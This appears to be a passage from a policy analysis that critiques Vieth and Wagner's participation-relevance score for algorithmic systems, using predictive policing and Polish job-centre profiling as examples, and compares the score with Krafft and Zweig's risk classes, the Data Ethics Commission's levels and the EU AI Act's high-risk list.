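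Two of the criteria also conflict with Vieth and Wagner's aim of measuring how strong an effect is, regardless of whether it is good or bad. Raters give points for discrimination if a system puts people at a disadvantage, and the first question under system change is whether the system undermines solidarity. A system that greatly reduced discrimination and strengthened solidarity could therefore score up to four points lower than an equally powerful harmful one. In the policing example, Vieth and Wagner read the discrimination criterion differently and gave 2 points for the potential to reduce *or* worsen discrimination. That reading fits their aim better, and rewording the two criteria would fix the problem.

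The study's advice on thresholds is also hard to reconcile. In the main text, Vieth and Wagner reject absolute statements, for example that systems with 6 points or more are particularly relevant to participation. In the summary, they suggest that users could filter out systems that score below 3, though they call this number an example that users can change. The website of reframe[Tech], a Bertelsmann Stiftung project, carries an excerpt that includes the suggested cut-off but leaves out the warning. There is no need for a fixed number. An authority with the staff to examine ten systems can rank all the systems by score and take the top ten. The landlord's software would stay on that list, near the bottom.

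All of this assumes that different people would give roughly the same scores. If one rater is half a point stricter than another on each of the seven criteria, their totals differ by 3.5, which is more than the gap between predictive policing and platform work. Vieth and Wagner report no trial with several raters. They regard disagreement as useful because it reveals people's different expectations and the options for action, and they recommend the score for workshops. This is a good defence of using the criteria to start a discussion, but a weaker one of the ranking, which depends on raters agreeing reasonably well. Publishing all seven numbers next to the total would help with both uses, since readers could see where two raters disagree.

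### Secrecy lowers the score

The rule that unknown facts get 0 is probably the most serious flaw. Platform work got 0 for reach because Vieth and Wagner could not assess it quickly, not because few people work through platforms. With a 2 for reach, its total would be 9.5 instead of 7.5, only one point below predictive policing. They also applied the rule unevenly, since they found the social embeddedness of predictive policing hard to assess too but gave it an estimated 1.5 points.

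The rule reasonably keeps raters from adding points on mere suspicion. But the operator usually knows the facts the rater lacks and can keep the score low by not disclosing them.

The profiling of unemployed people in Poland shows how large this effect can be. Vieth and Wagner describe the system but do not score it, so the numbers below are only an illustration. The first rater knows the law and the official description, and the second also knows how the system worked in practice.

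| | Without inside information | With inside information |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Competition | 2 | 2 |
| A2 Dependency | 2 | 2 |
| SE1 Self-determination | 0 | 2 |
| SE2 Adaptation | 0 | 1 |
| C1 Reach | 2 | 2 |
| C2 System change | 1 | 1 |
| C3 Discrimination | 0 | 2 |
| **PIP** | **7** | **12** |

Both filters get a score of 1. Both raters know that the job centres belong to the state, that unemployed people can't go to a competitor, and that the system covers the whole country. More than two million people were out of work there when the ministry began to prepare the system in 2012 (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). The three groups had different rights and duties, which justifies a score of at least 1 for system change.

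For the other criteria, the first rater has little information. Officially the software only advised the clerks, and the authorities did not disclose how it worked. The second rater knows that clerks hardly ever changed a result. This fact again counts twice, because it means that the clerks' influence was largely a formality (2) and that the result had authority in the office (1). The second rater also knows that the calculation used protected characteristics such as gender and that, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of the unemployed lost access to most programmes. This justifies a 2 for discrimination by the standard Vieth and Wagner applied to policing, where the potential for discrimination was enough. A stricter rater who wanted proof that a particular group fared worse might give a 1, for a total of 11.

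The Polish system ranks just below platform work on the first rater's figures. It ranks above predictive policing on the second rater's, whichever value is used for discrimination. Reading the law more carefully would not have resolved this difference. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, who had rare access to the algorithm, compared it with the law and found discrepancies that affected people's social and employment rights. They trace these largely to decisions that the ministry and the employment services made out of public view.

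The quick check is supposed to determine which systems get researched further, though Vieth and Wagner could fairly say that it comes before the research that uncovers such facts. It would help if raters calculated the total once with 0 and once with 2 for every unknown criterion, and published both totals. Platform work would then score between 7.5 and 9.5, and the Polish system, seen from outside, between 7 and 13. A wide range would be a reason to look more closely, and operators could narrow it by disclosing how their systems work.

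## Reception in Germany and other ways of grading systems

The clearest use of Vieth and Wagner's study came from its own publisher, the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Eleven months after the study, it published Krüger and Lischka's *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (2018), which collected proposals for making algorithms serve society. Krüger and Lischka repeated the definition of participation almost word for word, without citing the study at that point, and limited their survey to systems that affect participation in this sense.

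Krüger and Lischka turned to the study to ask when discrimination matters for participation. Any software that selects people treats them differently, and it can easily disadvantage a group unintentionally. They gave the example of an employer who wants applicants likely to stay long. Women more often leave a job after the birth of a child, so the software would favour men. Krüger and Lischka called Vieth and Wagner's answer "instruktiv" (instructive) and stressed that it is based on a system's influence and reach, not its field of use.

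Krüger and Lischka give two different summaries of the method. The first covers whether the system evaluates people, how powerful the operator is, how much people depend on the result and how far the system reaches. The second covers the operator's market position, the alternatives and how much room the algorithm leaves for human decisions. Together, the summaries include one of the two filters and four of the seven criteria: competition, dependency, self-determination and reach. They omit adaptation, system change and the score itself. They also omit discrimination, but only because that is what Krüger and Lischka want to assess.

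Dropping the score avoids the problems of adding up points, but it leaves no way to rank two systems when one has the more powerful operator and the other the greater reach. Omitting system change is a more serious loss, because an algorithm could slowly undermine the solidarity of public health insurance without having a dominant operator, and nothing in the two summaries would indicate this.

This praise is not independent, since Lischka headed the foundation's Ethics of Algorithms project and had co-written the study's preface. Outside the foundation, *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022) cites the study in passing, not for the score but for the expectation that people with software support will decide more efficiently.

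Adensamer and colleagues' own subject is close to the self-determination criterion, though. Clerks often have to check a computer's suggestions without knowing how it works, while handling more cases in the same time. Adensamer and colleagues argue that nobody should be held responsible for more than they have real power to decide. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed VerA, an online tool that helps organisations work out who is responsible for what. Someone scoring a system could ask the same questions to find out whether a clerk's right to overrule it is more than a formality.

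### Access to goods and rights

AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas of Automation*, the English edition of its 2019 atlas, also selects systems by their relevance to participation. The Bertelsmann Stiftung supported the project, but the introduction doesn't mention Vieth and Wagner. It defines participation as access to public goods and services and the ability to exercise one's rights. The atlas includes systems that hinder or improve either of these. It doesn't assign points, so an authority can't use it to decide which of two relevant systems to examine first.

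The atlas's definition is easier to apply than Vieth and Wagner's, because it only requires asking what a person can no longer get or do. The software used by Polish job centres clearly qualifies, since it cut people off from training and other help. The atlas also counts a functioning ecosystem as a public good, so its definition can cover the exhaust fumes in Wanzer.

But AlgorithmWatch adds that people's participation is limited when they lose access solely because of a characteristic such as sex, age, origin, health, education or occupation. That list is longer than the AGG's, which doesn't include social status. This criterion still applies poorly to welfare software whose errors affect claimants at random, a case that Vieth and Wagner's material minimum covers.

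### Harm and the chance of a second opinion

In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, written for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, Krafft and Zweig (2019) proposed a three-step scheme with legal duties attached. They concentrated on systems that learn from data.

1. Estimate the harm that wrong judgements could do. This is the sum of the harm to individuals, plus any harm to society that goes beyond that sum. One false story in a newsfeed costs a reader a few seconds, but millions of them can destroy trust in a government.
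2. Ask how easily people can get a second judgement, either from a competing provider or from a human. Tax offices have a monopoly, but a taxpayer can object to an automated assessment and have an official look at it again.
3. Plot the system on a matrix with these two axes and read off its class, from 0 to 4. Each class up to 3 adds duties to those of the classes below it.

| Class | Example | Main requirements |
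|---|---|---|
| 0 | Personalised advertisements for clothes | No permanent duties, and tests only on suspicion |
| 1 | Google's search engine | Name the learning method and quality measure, explain how people use the results, and let outsiders test the system |
| 2 | Job advertisements on the platform Stepstone | Name the training and input data, and let inspectors recalculate the quality |
| 3 | Choosing who sees which election advertisement | Hand over the training data, open the learning process to inspection, and use only explainable methods |
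| 4 | Possibly personalised advertising for medical services | Don't use a learning system, unless its benefits demonstrably outweigh the risk |

All five examples are recommendation systems, and the technology behind them can be the same. Krafft and Zweig therefore agree with Vieth and Wagner that one has to grade a particular use of software, not the software itself. They also reject the popular idea of an "Algorithmen-TÜV", a body that would approve algorithms the way Germany's TÜV inspects cars, because nobody can approve an algorithm without knowing where people will use it.

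The first step can identify harm that Vieth and Wagner's filter would miss. In a survey of air passengers, 35 percent of Ryanair customers who hadn't paid extra for their seats were sitting apart from their group, compared with 18 percent on average. When the Royal Aeronautical Society considered evacuations, this became more than an annoyance, because separated families may run towards each other and against the flow of people leaving. Seat-assignment software would probably score 0 in Vieth and Wagner's method because it doesn't evaluate anyone.

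The two methods also treat missing information in opposite ways. Vieth and Wagner give an unknown criterion 0 points, while Krafft and Zweig assume the worst case. In 2017 more than 4,000 people donated their Google search results to a research project, which found hardly any personalisation. Krafft and Zweig therefore keep the search engine in class 1. They put Facebook's newsfeed in class 2 because outsiders could not run a similar test on it.

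Their rule is better for classifications that lead to legal duties, because an operator can lower a system's class by opening it to tests. But the rule needs a limit, because if an inspector knows almost nothing about a small company's harmless program, assuming the worst could subject the company to duties meant for far more dangerous systems. A sensible limit would be to assume the worst only about facts that the operator could reasonably disclose.

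Telematics car insurance shows how far the results can differ. Vieth and Wagner gave it 2.5 points and thought a closer study could leave it out. Krafft and Zweig also note that it is voluntary and drivers can choose an ordinary policy, but they want insurers to provide a permanent interface through which outsiders can check for discrimination, since a wrong rating costs drivers money and hurts those with low incomes most. If the insurance market changed drastically, they would reassess the system and might call for a ban.

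Vieth and Wagner recommend workshops to bring out disagreements, while Krafft and Zweig recommend them to get participants to agree, as far as possible, on where a system belongs. The goals differ because the schemes have different purposes. A company can't carry out its duties if half of a workshop puts its system in class 1 and the other half puts it in class 3.

The second axis resembles Vieth and Wagner's criteria of competition and dependency. Krafft and Zweig cite two other papers from the Bertelsmann series but not "Teilhabe, ausgerechnet". The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since risk regulators have long asked whether those affected have an alternative.

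The Data Ethics Commission, a panel of 16 experts appointed by the German government, published another scheme in October 2019. It grades a system by how severe the possible harm is and how likely it is to happen, and sorts systems into five levels:

- Level 1, with negligible potential for harm, needs no special measures.
- Level 2, with some potential for harm, brings duties such as publishing a risk assessment, and authorities can check the system afterwards.
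- Level 3, with regular or significant potential for harm, can also require approval before use.
- Level 4, with serious potential for harm, can add a live interface through which authorities monitor the system continuously.
- Level 5, with unacceptable potential for harm, leads to a partial or complete ban.

Grading a system too high has more serious consequences under the Commission's scheme than under Vieth and Wagner's method. Under their method, someone spends a few days studying a harmless system, whereas under the Commission's, a useful system may need a permit or be banned. The Commission therefore needs a much firmer basis for its grades than a check of two or three pages. It also recommended that the European Union adopt a general regulation on algorithmic systems.

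### The AI Act's list of uses

The European Union adopted such a law, the AI Act, in 2024, but it assigns high-risk status differently. Some systems qualify because they are safety components of products such as medical devices, and others because their intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the list covers areas such as employment, education, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Within each area it names specific uses, such as ranking job applicants.

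A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, the provider must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can demand to see the assessment.

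The two approaches rank systems quite differently. The table includes three of the systems that Vieth and Wagner scored, and a hypothetical small firm that uses a learning program to rank job applicants. The firm has many competitors and few applicants, and its owner reads the applications herself. A rater might give it 1 point for possible discrimination and half a point each for self-determination and adaptation.

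| System | Vieth and Wagner's score | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary forecasts for areas | 10.5 | Probably not high-risk |
| Software that assigns and rates platform work | 7.5 | High-risk if it assigns work by behaviour or personal traits, or evaluates workers |
| Telematics car insurance | 2.5 | Not on the list |
| Ranking applicants at one small firm | About 2 | High-risk |

The high-risk rules probably do not cover the system with the highest score, although they do cover the one with the lowest. The list of high-risk uses includes police software that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim, but burglary forecasts like those of Precobs assess areas.

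Precobs might not count as AI under the Act, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Krüger and Lischka class it as a system that doesn't learn and whose developers built its model step by step. The profiling in Polish job centres, which used a questionnaire and fixed scores, could fall outside the Act for the same reason, although public benefits are on the list. The boundary isn't sharp, since the European Union also includes expert systems among the types of AI that testing bodies may have to assess. Vieth and Wagner's first filter avoids this difficulty because it depends only on whether a computer runs the algorithm.

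A list has advantages, however. A company can find out its duties before it builds anything, whereas nobody knows a product's reach until people use it. A list also doesn't depend on how strict a rater is. And it protects people who apply to small firms, for whom an unfair rejection is as bad as one from a large company. If a thousand small firms buy the same program, a rater who scores each use separately will give it a low score because its reach is small, and will miss that together these uses can shut a person out of a whole labour market.

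The case for scoring is strongest where legislators didn't foresee a use, or where a listed field contains both trivial and very powerful systems. The Act gives a hiring program the same high-risk status whether it ranks twenty applicants or two million. An authority with a small staff could use something like Vieth and Wagner's questions to decide which hiring programs to inspect first, and to look for powerful systems that the list leaves out.

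The score is therefore more useful as a supplement to the list than as a replacement for it. Krüger and Lischka already saw that influence and reach don't answer every question. Although they had praised Vieth and Wagner for not grading by field, they expected fields such as health, education and security to each need their own answers about fairness.

### What applies in late 2026

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply, nor do the duties that follow, which include risk management, good-quality data, documentation and human oversight. Certain operators, mainly public bodies, will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. This requirement is the part of the Act closest to Vieth and Wagner's concerns.

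These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. The European Union postponed both dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the product safety systems.

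The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits using only a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict that they will commit a crime. Like the high-risk list, it concerns forecasts about individuals.

Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. If a hiring program is already on the market when the rules start, its provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.
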